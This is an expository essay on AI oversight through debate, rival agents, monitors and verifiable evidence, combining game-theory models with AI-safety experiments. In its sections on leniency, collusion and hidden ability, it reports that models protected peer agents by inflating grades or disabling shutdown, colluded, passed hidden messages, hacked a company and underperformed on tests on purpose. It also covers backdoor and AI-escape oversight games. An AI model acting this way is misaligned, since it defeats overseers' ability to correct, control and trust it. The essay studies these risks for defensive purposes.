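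Those two correlations, 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The study tested 15 models with freely available weights, using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, it was slightly higher across families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so developers should measure the pair they plan to use rather than assume that models from different makers will make different mistakes. The models judged fixed claims separately, with no reward for finding fault, and a rival with a reason to look harder might do better.

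Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

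### Leniency, truces and collusion

A rival may also notice an error and not report it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave models tasks that affected whether another AI agent would survive. In one task, the model graded 20 of the other agent's answers, which deserved to fail, knowing that a low score would lead to that agent's removal. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, for example by inflating its grade or disabling the shutdown mechanism, although nobody had told them to. The rate of such behavior reached 99% in some conditions. Models were more protective of agents that had cooperated with them before, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

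*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found the same pattern in five of the models, though one model's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models tested protected the human about as much as they had the AI agent. This suggests that the models are lenient in general rather than especially loyal to other AIs, although the cause is unknown. In the one model family where the replication compared sizes, larger models were less protective on the whole.

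Neither study rewarded the evaluator for exposing failures, so they show how models behave when no incentive counteracts their leniency. The results still matter for debate, because a rival that expects the loser to be shut down might go easy on a delegate.

Rivals could also go easy on each other because it benefits them both, which is impossible in a single constant-sum debate but possible over many. Two equally good agents each win half the time whether they attack each other or observe a truce. If attacking takes effort, or leads developers to retrain both agents, they both prefer the truce. An agent that breaks the truce gains in the next debate, so a truce normally lasts only if the other agent can detect the breach and retaliate. Developers can make this harder by changing the pairings and giving agents no memory of earlier debates. Copies of one model might not need retaliation, if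 each expects the other to choose as it does.

If a delegate and a rival coordinate fully, the principal may in effect have only one adviser. Battaglini and Bénabou's *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination* shows that when lobbyists can share information and plan together, the equilibrium is equivalent to one with a single lobbyist.

A more radical argument is that very capable AIs would unite against their overseers. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares them to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Misaligned AIs would be most tempted to rebel when they had nearly finished work that would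 give humanity an aligned superintelligence, because finishing it would end their last chance of taking control. The supplement adds that models can already send each other hidden messages, even when trained separately.

A rival that informs on a plot gets a reward R. If it joins instead, it has a probability q of succeeding and getting a share S of whatever the AIs seize. Leaving aside any punishment for failure, it informs only if R is greater than qS. S could be enormous, and the overseer can offer no more than it controls, but if q is close to zero, a modest reward is enough. One reply to this argument is that rivalry can work while the AIs are too weak to take control even together, which the story of the treasure chest seems to allow.

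Another reply is that a single informer is enough to expose a plot. If ten agents each had a 90% chance of keeping the secret, and they decided independently, all ten would keep it only 35% of the time. The conspirators would also have to trust each other to share the gains afterwards. Both points are weaker if the agents are copies, or were trained so similarly that they make the same choice. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* also describes an incident of unplanned cooperation, in which OpenAI's internal agents built an unauthorised message board, helped each other, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The replies support using rivals to oversee systems that could not take control together, but give little reason to rely on rivals when the systems could.

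### When interests only partly conflict

Developers may not know what a trained agent wants, and a second agent with unknown aims is not always worth adding. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, Karakoç (2022) studied experts who each know privately whether their own bias is moderate or extreme. If the decision maker is worried enough about extreme bias, one expert can be better than two. Independent information can also come with more bias. Park and Squintani (2024) describe a leader who can consult either an adviser with similar views, whose information overlaps with the leader's own, or a more biased adviser with independent information. A developer faces a similar choice between a trusted rival that resembles the delegate and an unfamiliar one that might notice different errors.

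Three recent models replace strict opposition with weaker or different assumptions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, require the user's interests to lie near a mixture of the agents' interests. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be agent i's payoff, both between 0 and 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to at most 1, and a constant c, such that

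|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. The smaller ε is, the better the mixture matches the user's interests.

They give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies, each with one drug and one model. Each model's payoff is the same as the doctor's, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Exactly one model gets the extra 0.3 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the models' average payoff is the doctor's payoff plus 0.1 and the biases cancel out. If one company has no model, the average payoff of the other two models is the doctor's payoff plus 0.15 for either of their sponsors' drugs, but only the doctor's payoff for the third drug.

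In the game, each AI provider commits to a rule for conversing, much as a company does when it releases a trained model. The user knows these rules and responds as well as she can. Suppose that one provider alone could lead her to the best choice that everyone's information allows, but that her payoff falls more than 2ε short of what that choice would give. Because her payoff is close to a weighted sum of the providers' payoffs, at least one provider would also gain if she made the best choice. That provider would change its rule to inform her, so this was not an equilibrium. Competition therefore gives her almost the payoff that a perfectly aligned adviser would.

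Collina and colleagues proved two related results. The first covers a user who converses in a simple, truthful way and does not always choose perfectly. In the second, the user tests all the agents and then relies only on the best one, so the result needs no assumptions about how information is distributed.

An ordinary debate does not meet the condition that some mixture of the agents' payoffs be close to the user's payoff. If two debaters care only about winning, their payoffs don't depend on the truth, so no mixture of those payoffs does either. The user's payoff does depend on the truth, so any mixture must differ from it by at least 0.5 in some case, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result requires agents that have some stake in the user being right, as well as biases that offset each other.

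Their experiments tested whether suitable mixtures exist. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's interests. They reworded its prompt 100 times to create slightly different "AIs". The best mixture of these AIs matched the original ratings much better than the best single AI. They found the same with film ratings and with human answers to opinion polls. When they simulated the version where the user picks one agent, the user did at least as well as the theory predicts.

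These results show that a good mixture can exist, but Collina and colleagues used the target ratings to find it, and the simulated agents had payoffs set in advance. Rewording a prompt may also produce more evenly scattered errors than training does. Averaging the models will not remove the bias if they are all misaligned in the same direction, which the evidence on shared factual errors makes plausible.

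Bergemann and colleagues change the agents' rewards so that each one's best action depends on what the other does. Two agents know the state, and each chooses an action. The principal wants both actions to match the state. It doesn't know the agents' biases, but it knows the curve that relates them, along which a larger upward bias in one agent goes with a larger downward bias in the other. In the simplest case, where the biases are always equal and opposite, the rewards amount to a penalty on both agents proportional to the squared gap between their actions.

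Suppose the agents' biases are +1/12 and −1/12, as with the spender and the saver. If the penalty is 4.5 times the squared gap between their actions, one agent acts 1/120 above the state and the other 1/120 below it, instead of 1/12 above and below. With this penalty, the gap between their actions is always a tenth of the difference between their biases, so the principal can infer from a gap of 1/60 that the biases differ by 1/6. Since the biases are equal and opposite, each has a size of 1/12. The principal can bring both actions as close to the state as it likes by making the penalty harsher.

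If one agent's bias were always twice the other's, penalising both equally would produce a compromise that favours the more biased agent. The rewards correct for this by penalising that agent about twice as heavily. But the principal must know how the two biases are related. Suppose it assumes they are equal and opposite when they are really +1/4 and +1/12. The gap between the two actions is again 1/60, but both actions are now about 1/6 too high, so the agents' agreement doesn't reveal the bias they share. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to set the rewards when the biases could be anything.

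A designer could also reward each agent according to how well its report about itself predicts the other agent's report. Large enough rewards of this kind can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that agents of different types have different expectations about their peers. But the designer has to know what each type expects, which is hard when an AI system's aims are uncertain.

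*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) lets the agents choose which of two possible answers to defend. Every agent knows which answer is true. The agents announce their answers one after another, and if they all agree, the human must accept that answer. If not, each agent presents a piece of evidence for its answer in every round, and the human adds up the evidence without allowing for the agents having selected it. Each agent mainly wants to be chosen by the human, who picks at random among the agents that gave the winning answer.

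Sornwanee proved that if the true answer is slightly easier to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong, an even number of agents will all tell the truth and an odd number will all lie.

With two agents, the truthful one wins any disagreement because its evidence is slightly stronger. The second agent therefore tells the truth whatever the first has said, and the first, expecting this, tells the truth as well. With three agents, two liars can present more evidence than one truthful agent. If the first two disagree, the third can make either answer win and will share the win with one other agent either way. It therefore lies, because it slightly prefers a wrong answer. The second agent expects this and lies even if the first has told the truth, because it would rather share a win with one agent than with two. The first agent lies too, because it would otherwise be the only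 truthful agent and lose.

The pattern reverses if the false answer is slightly easier to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right. The agents then all tell the truth if their number is odd and all lie if it is even. These results depend on agents with perfect foresight and a human who counts evidence instead of judging its quality, so they are a poor guide to how many agents to use. But they show that adding an agent to a pair that works can make the outcome worse, and that agents may stop opposing each other if they are free to choose their sides, which assigning sides prevents.

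### A test of opposition

A useful test has to distinguish a rival that doesn't notice an error from one that notices it and stays silent. Researchers can plant errors in a delegate's work and first ask the rival about each piece of work in a separate session, where they reward it for accuracy and its answers don't affect the delegate. They can then run the debates and count how many of the errors it recognised are ones it also exposes to the judge. If the rival recognises 80 of 100 errors and exposes 60 of those, it fails to expose 20 because it didn't recognise them and another 20 probably because of its incentives. A colluding rival might hide what it knows in the private session too, so researchers should compare its answers with probes of its internal activity.

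To pass, a rival should expose nearly every error it recognises and rarely object to sound work. It should expose those errors no less often when the delegate is a copy of itself, when it believes the delegate will be shut down for losing, or when it believes nobody is scoring the debate.

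## Whether the rivals know enough to catch the delegate

A rival can expose only the errors it recognises. Most theorems about several experts avoid this problem by assuming that every expert knows the state exactly. That assumption fits AI oversight poorly because the delegate may know things that neither the rival nor the judge knows.

A rival can still deter deliberate errors without catching all of them. Suppose the delegate gains G if an error passes and loses L whenever the judge upholds an objection to its work. The rival objects to a share d of faulty work and a share f of sound work, and the judge upholds every objection. Sound work then costs the delegate fL on average, while faulty work earns it (1 − d)G − dL. The delegate does at least as well with sound work if

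(d − f)L ≥ (1 − d)G.

If the rival objects to 60% of faulty work and 10% of sound work, a penalty of 0.8 times the gain is enough. If it objects to only 20% of faulty work and still 10% of sound work, the penalty must be eight times the gain. If it objects to both kinds of work equally often, no penalty is enough.

Penalties don't help with honest mistakes, and a share 1 − d of those still gets through. A dishonest delegate can choose which errors to make. A rival might recognise 90% of ordinary bugs but only 5% of the bugs that appear when two payments arrive at the same moment, so the delegate could introduce a bug of the second kind. Deterrence therefore depends on the recognition rate for the errors the rival is worst at recognising.

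### Agents that hide their ability

Developers can estimate these rates by testing the rival, but a capable rival may fail tests on purpose, so its score is only a minimum for what it can do. Bergemann and colleagues assume in their model that a strong rival can imitate a weak one but not the reverse. They cite experiments in which AI models deliberately scored lower after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge.

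In one example, a developer tests an agent and then caps its actions, much as a company might limit what an employee can spend. The state is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the developer knows the agent's bias b, the best cap is 1 − b, so a more biased agent should have a tighter cap. The agent hits this cap whenever the state is above 1 − 2b, and the average state in that range is also 1 − b.

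Suppose a weak agent can take actions up to 0.7 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong agent can take actions up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The developer wants to let the weak agent take any action it can and cap the strong one at 0.6. But the strong agent can fail the test on purpose and get the weak agent's limit of 0.7. Bergemann and colleagues proved that when bias rises with ability, testing is no better for the developer than setting a single cap for every agent.

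If the biases are reversed, the developer wants to cap the strong agent at 0.9 and the weak one at 0.6. Testing then works as well as if the developer already knew each agent's ability and bias, because the strong agent has no reason to fail the test and the weak one can't pass it.

A rival also has a reason to look weak if developers respond to its successes by restricting or retraining it, so developers should make sure that a rival is never worse off for showing more skill. Hidden ability in the delegate is harder to deal with. A delegate that scores slightly higher than the rival may be far ahead, because its score shows only the minimum it can do. The main claim of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is that debate training can limit the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, provided that the model does not deliberately underperform during training.

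### A monitor that knows the agent but not the task

A weaker AI might know what the delegate wants even if it can't judge the delegate's work. Bergemann and colleagues study a monitor that knows a strong agent's bias exactly but can't observe the state of the world. In the software example, this monitor could not find a bug but would know that the delegate cares too much about speed. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a monitor might learn the delegate's bias from its written reasoning.

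The strong agent sees the state and acts. The monitor, which may have a bias of its own, can have one of three powers over it:

- **Approval:** the monitor either lets the agent act freely or imposes an action of 1/2, the principal's best choice without information.
- **Permitted actions:** the monitor chooses which actions to allow, for example by setting a cap.
- **Rewards:** the monitor makes the agent's reward depend on its action. If the agent's bias is b, a charge of 2b for each unit of action makes it choose exactly the state.

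Their formulas give the principal these average losses:

| Monitor's power | Monitor unbiased, agent's bias 0.3 | Monitor's bias 0.1, agent's bias 0.3 | Monitor's bias 0.1, agent unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Permitted actions | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Rewards | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An unbiased monitor does better with more power. A biased monitor that can set rewards uses them to get the action it wants. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the agent has a bias of 0.3 with some probability and none otherwise. If the monitor sets rewards, the agent always acts 0.1 too high, even if it has no bias of its own. Approval is best for the principal if the probability that the agent is biased is below about 9%, permitted actions are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%.

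The principal can do even better by limiting which rewards the monitor can choose. Under this scheme, the monitor reports the agent's bias, and a fixed rule sets the charge that would cancel it. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would like to report an agent's bias of 0.3 as 0.2, so that the agent's action ends up 0.1 too high. To prevent this, the rule also allows two extreme actions, such as 1.6 and −0.6. It sets their rewards so that the agent takes one only if the action it would otherwise want is below 0 or above 1.

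After an honest report, that never happens. After a report of 0.2, it happens whenever the state is above 0.9, and the agent then chooses 1.6, which is bad for both the monitor and the principal. Reporting 0.2 would raise the monitor's average loss from 0.01 to about 0.03, so the monitor reports honestly. Bergemann and colleagues proved that a suitable set of rewards of this kind leads the agent to choose the principal's ideal action, whatever the agent's bias and the state.

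The result assumes squared losses, a principal that can commit to the rule, a known limit on the monitor's bias and a monitor that sees the agent's bias exactly. The last assumption seems the hardest to meet. If an honest monitor misreads a bias of 0.30 as 0.25, the agent would act 0.05 too high under a simple charge, for a loss of 0.0025. When the rule also allows the extreme actions whose threat keeps the monitor honest, the agent also chooses 1.6 in 5% of states, and the loss rises to about 0.022.

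### Experts who choose what to learn

An agent's knowledge also depends on what it chooses to examine. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) studied two experts who each choose a test to run. The decision maker sees which tests they chose but not the results, which the experts report by cheap talk. The experts share the same interests, which differ from the decision maker's.

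If both experts choose the same test, they see the same result, so contradictory reports prove that one of them lied. The decision maker doesn't know which one, so needs a response that hurts both experts whatever the true result was. Atakan and colleagues proved that such a response always exists when the experts have chosen the test that suits them best. Both then report honestly, and they do as well as they would if they could bind themselves to tell the truth.

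In their example, the decision maker starts with a 45% probability that the state is 1 rather than 0. The experts choose a test that lowers this to 30% or raises it to 60%, with equal probability. Either expert alone would have a reason to misreport both results, but together they tell the truth. The decision maker therefore gets honest reports of a rather uninformative test. If the test revealed the state exactly, honest reporting would not be an equilibrium, because the decision maker's best action would be the worst one for the experts.

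Atakan and colleagues found that in almost every case where the experts gain from influencing the decision, there is an equilibrium in which the decision maker also gains, though sometimes the experts must choose a different test. The decision maker learns nothing useful if the experts can never gain from influencing the decision, for example when both want exactly the opposite of what the decision maker wants.

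The result doesn't carry over directly to debate, because in a constant-sum game no response can hurt both sides. But it shows why agreement between a delegate and a reviewer may be less reassuring than it looks. Both could report honestly on tests of the payment software that were unlikely to find its worst flaw. The principal can avoid this by choosing the tests itself.

Choosing the agents involves a trade-off. A rival with different information may find errors the delegate missed, but what the two know must overlap enough for the rival to tell when the delegate is lying.

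### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how much a critic must know to be useful. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic's job was to help it check the answer rather than to reveal hidden information.

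They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate helped in three of the five pairings:

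| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts where the judge checked for itself, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
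| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% and 53% |

A judge's ability to solve the problems does not explain how much it gains from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles and gained a lot, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Being better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough to explain the gains either, since this was true of every strong model.

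Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that the successful pairings met. The critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was without a critic, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges often summarised what the critic said instead of checking it. Judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of their critics, which suggests that the critic's skill roughly limits how well this kind of debate can work.

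In the successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 points and left the share of right answers they rejected roughly unchanged. The reduction is useful in training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it. A second consultant arguing for its own answer did not help as a critic did. It made no clear difference with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge and lowered the score by 5.6 points with Qwen3-4B.

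Rebuttals added nothing in the successful pairings. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who saw the full debate, and they gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a round of rebuttal restores full revelation, but both experts know the state and choose their claims strategically. The AI models that Elasky and colleagues tested had no training in debate, and their tasks left little room for arguments too large for a critic to refute. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

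A critic helps less when the judge is better. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge of the same transcripts, the score under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the score under debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also raised the consultancy score and reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which they consider the safer estimate for that pairing.

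Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The results for those two pairings also don't rule out a real gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. The critic was free to agree with the answer, so the experiment is better evidence about what a rival must know than about the effect of forcing it to object.

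### Wider gaps in ability

Other evidence suggests that a critic can be much weaker than the model it checks. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models answered questions and criticised answers, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, assessed both. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its verdicts on other answers. For all eight models, agreement was between 88% and 96%. However, high overall agreement doesn't show how many subtle errors a critic found, or that the critic knew more than the judge it was meant to help.

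A model can fail a simple check even when it has all the information it needs. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a model checking a solution to a problem in which Sara earns $4 for each lawn she mows after the first four. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved an answer in which she was paid for every lawn.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A 400-point lead in the ratings for a game means 10-to-1 odds of winning it. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and separately measured how skill in four oversight games rose with that rating.

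When a system is 400 points above its overseer in general ability, oversight has an estimated 51.7% chance of succeeding in debate. The estimate is 13.5% in Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden traitor, 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game where a simulated AI tries to escape from a company. These estimates already allow for oversight in steps, where a model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. All of them fall as the gap widens, although debate levels off near 50%.

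The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. It also measures the gap between the judge and two equally strong debaters. The backdoor game is closer to the case of a delegate facing a weaker rival. One model hid a flaw in a program that still passed its tests, and another inspected the code. Stronger models did better at writing backdoors mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

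That result is mildly encouraging for weak rivals, but the backdoors were short and often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, whose general ratings differed by at most 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations.

Peer prediction is a way to use a weak model without asking it to judge who is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had a weak model estimate how likely one agent's answer was, both before and after it saw another agent's answer. The second agent's score was

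log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

If seeing the second answer raises the estimated probability of the first from 20% to 40%, the second agent scores log 2. Honest answers tend to score well because they carry information about the truth, which helps predict other honest answers.

The method did better as the gap between the weak model and the agents grew. It distinguished honest from deceptive answers even when the agents were more than 100 times the size of the weak model. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Scores from a 135-million-parameter model also helped retrain a deceptive 8-billion-parameter model, which recovered most of its lost accuracy.

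Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if the agents and the weak model share prior beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of them with sufficiently varied beliefs. Their theorems don't cover agents that collude. The score depends only on what one answer reveals about others, so it gives a delegate no reason to be honest about something that only it knows. Peer prediction can make up for a weak judge, but it needs peers that know some of what the delegate knows.

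### A test of the rival's skill

Developers can test whether a rival knows enough by having it check work on tasks where they can establish the right answer. The test needs both sound work and work with errors, including errors that a model as strong as the delegate has tried to hide from this particular rival. Rewarding that model for every error it gets past the rival makes it less likely to hold back. Random bugs would be too easy a test, since a dishonest delegate would look for errors the rival is likely to miss.

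The judge should classify the work alone, then the rival should classify it, and then the judge should classify it again after hearing the rival. Suppose there are 100 faulty programs and 100 sound ones. The judge alone rejects 40 of the faulty programs and 10 of the sound ones, while the rival objects to 70 of the faulty programs and 10 of the sound ones. The rival therefore catches faults that the judge misses. If the judge still rejects only 45 faulty programs after hearing the rival, the rival knows enough but the judge isn't using the rival's knowledge.

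To pass, the rival should classify the delegate's work clearly more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge should come close to the rival's accuracy after hearing the rival. For each type of error the delegate could make on purpose, the rival's rates of correct objections (d) and false objections (f), counting only objections that the judge upholds, should also satisfy (d − f)L ≥ (1 − d)G. Developers should repeat the test whenever they upgrade the delegate, because a rival that could catch the old version's errors may miss the new version's.

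## Evidence that the judge can check

When debaters care only about winning, claims that the judge can't check give the judge no information, because both sides can make the same claims whatever the truth is. Verifiable evidence removes this symmetry. For example, a rival can show the judge a test where the payment software charges a customer twice, but only if the software really does that. A real flaw therefore gives the rival an argument it would not otherwise have.

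In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition helps a decision maker who depends on verifiable information from people with a stake in the outcome. They found that a sophisticated decision maker who understands the subject and knows what each party wants may not need competition. A less sophisticated one can still decide well if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

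### One party and a sceptical judge

An expert who can prove the state may reveal it even without a rival, because the principal treats silence as bad news. Economists call this the unravelling argument. A sceptical principal can treat vague evidence the same way. If the delegate proves that at least seven of the software's ten payment routes work, the principal concludes that exactly seven do, so a delegate with nine working routes gains by proving nine.

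The argument is weaker when the principal can only approve or reject the software. Suppose its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the principal should approve it only above 0.4. The average quality is 0.5, so a principal with no evidence approves. If the principal infers nothing from the delegate's silence, the delegate has no reason to prove anything, because it already gets the approval it wants. Lipman (2023) points out in *Hotelling Lectures* that this is also an equilibrium. In it, the principal approves every program, including the 40% it should reject.

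This outcome can't occur if a rival wants the software rejected and can also prove facts about its quality. Whenever the quality is below 0.4, the rival proves it and the principal rejects the software.

### Opposed parties and a naive judge

The rival's proof works even if the principal has never wondered why the delegate was silent. Suppose a naive judge takes evidence at face value, and the evidence so far points to the wrong decision. If some party prefers the right decision and can prove the facts that justify it, that party will do so, and the judge will change its mind. This is why Milgrom and Roberts found that strong enough opposition can reduce or even eliminate the need for the judge to have prior knowledge and think strategically.

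AI debate meets half of this requirement by design. When two agents defend opposite answers, one of them always benefits from the right verdict, but whether it can prove its case depends on the task. Two reviewers who both benefit from the software being approved fail the requirement even with perfect evidence, because neither has a reason to reveal flaws. The judge would then have to be suspicious of what they leave out.

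### Refuting a false claim

The party that wants the right decision can sometimes persuade the judge with only partial proof. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that surprisingly little proof is enough when the judge knows only that the speakers have conflicting preferences.

Lipman's *Language and Economics* (2002) describes a judge who must decide how much damage a defendant did to a claimant, as a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The claimant wants a high award and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low award and can prove only that the damage is not some particular amount, if that is true.

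If the judge hears two pieces of evidence from the defendant and nothing from the claimant, it can rule out two amounts and may learn almost nothing else. Even 500 pieces could leave 500 amounts possible. Suppose instead that the claimant first names an amount, without evidence, and the defendant then has one chance to disprove it. The judge awards 1 if the defendant succeeds and the named amount otherwise. If the true damage is 400 and the claimant says 400, the defendant cannot disprove it, and the award is 400. If the claimant says 500, the defendant proves that the damage is not 500, and the award is 1. The claimant therefore tells the truth, and the judge learns the exact amount.

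Believing every unrefuted claim works perfectly when the defendant can refute false claims, but not when the defendant has no evidence. The claimant can then say 1,000 whatever the damage was, and the judge will award 1,000 each time. If all amounts are equally likely, the award is about 500 too high on average. A judge who ignored both parties and always awarded 500 would do better and be wrong by only 250 on average.

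Even a small gap in the evidence does a lot of harm. Suppose the defendant can disprove any false claim up to 900 but none above it. Claimants with little damage will then claim more than 900, so the judge cannot take such claims literally. If the judge wants the smallest average squared error, there is an equilibrium in which it awards about 348 for any claim above 900. Every claimant with damage of 347 or less claims more than 900. Claimants whose damage is above 900 get the same award because they cannot show that their claims are true. Claimants with damage from 348 to 900 do better by telling the truth. The defendant can refute false claims for all but 100 of the 1,000 possible amounts, but the judge can no longer tell 447 of those amounts apart.

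A dishonest delegate would look for a gap like this. If the rival can refute false claims about everything except how the software behaves under heavy load, the delegate will want to base its argument on that behavior. The judge then can't rely on honest claims about heavy load either.

Under Lipman and Seppi's general rule, the judge believes a claim unless someone refutes it. Every speaker must get a turn, and for any two conclusions the judge might reach, one speaker must prefer the first and another must prefer the second. The judge does not need to know who prefers what.

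The rule also needs a burden of proof, because some false claims are impossible to refute. Lipman gives the example of a company that can prove a minimum for its profits but not a maximum. Suppose it earned 10 million. If someone claims it earned 5 million, proving profits of at least 10 million refutes the claim. If someone claims 15 million, no evidence can refute it, so the judge should accept that claim only from a speaker who proves profits of at least 15 million.

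The same is true of claims about software. The judge can accept the claim that a program has no bugs until the rival produces a failing test, since a single one refutes it. If the rival claims that there is a bug somewhere, it should have to show the bug, because testing can rarely refute that claim.

### Advocates who may have nothing to show

Accepting a claim until someone refutes it is risky if the rival may not have found the evidence against it. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied an arbitrator who can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know. The unravelling argument then fails, because the arbitrator can't tell whether a party that shows nothing is hiding evidence or has none.

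In a standard model that Lipman describes, a single party has proof only some of the time. Suppose a program's quality is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the delegate has proof of it three quarters of the time. The principal tries to estimate the quality, and the delegate wants a high estimate. Let v be the principal's estimate when the delegate shows nothing. The delegate shows its proof only if the quality is above v, so v must be the average over delegates with no proof and delegates hiding a quality below v:

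v = (1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × v × v/2) / (1/4 + 3/4 × v).

The solution is v = 1/3. The delegate shows nothing half the time, and in half of those cases it is hiding a bad result. The principal's estimate is right on average, but the principal can't tell a bad program from an undocumented one.

A rival with the same proof would solve this problem. The rival would reveal any quality below what the judge would estimate if neither spoke, and the delegate would reveal any quality above it. Both would be silent only when there was no proof.

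More often, each side has to find its own evidence, and either may fail. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator learn something even when neither side proves its case.

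In a simplified example, half of all programs have a serious flaw. The rival finds proof of the flaw in 80% of flawed programs, and the delegate can prove that there is no flaw in 30% of sound ones. That leaves 45% of all cases without proof from either side: 10% where the program is flawed and 35% where it is sound. The judge should therefore approve the program when neither side has proof, and will be wrong in 10% of all cases. An investigator who finds the truth 55% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, has to guess in the other 45% of cases and gets half of them wrong, which is 22.5% of all cases. The judge does better because the rival's failure to find a flaw is evidence that there isn't one.

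The judge has to know how good each side is at finding evidence. If the rival found only 10% of flaws, the same silence would occur with a flawed program in 45% of all cases and with a sound one in 35%, so the judge should reject the program. The judge should also consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the original example, the judge should approve after silence only if approving a flawed program does less than 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

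Shin's result may not hold if the parties can falsify evidence. Shin suspected this, and Vaccari confirmed that the lone investigator can be better when information is not fully verifiable. The two approaches can also be combined, with a judge who hears both sides and can investigate. Demougin and Fluet found that instructions about the burden of proof can help courts avoid inefficient outcomes, but are unnecessary if the court can take a more active role.

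### When showing evidence has a price

Producing and showing evidence can be a burden. A delegate may need hours of computing time to run a test, and its developer may not want a competitor to see the code. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied parties who cannot lie but can hide what they know, and whose information comes from separate sources. They found that when showing evidence is burdensome, each party shows less if another party is also informing the judge. The judge can be worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two have opposed interests.

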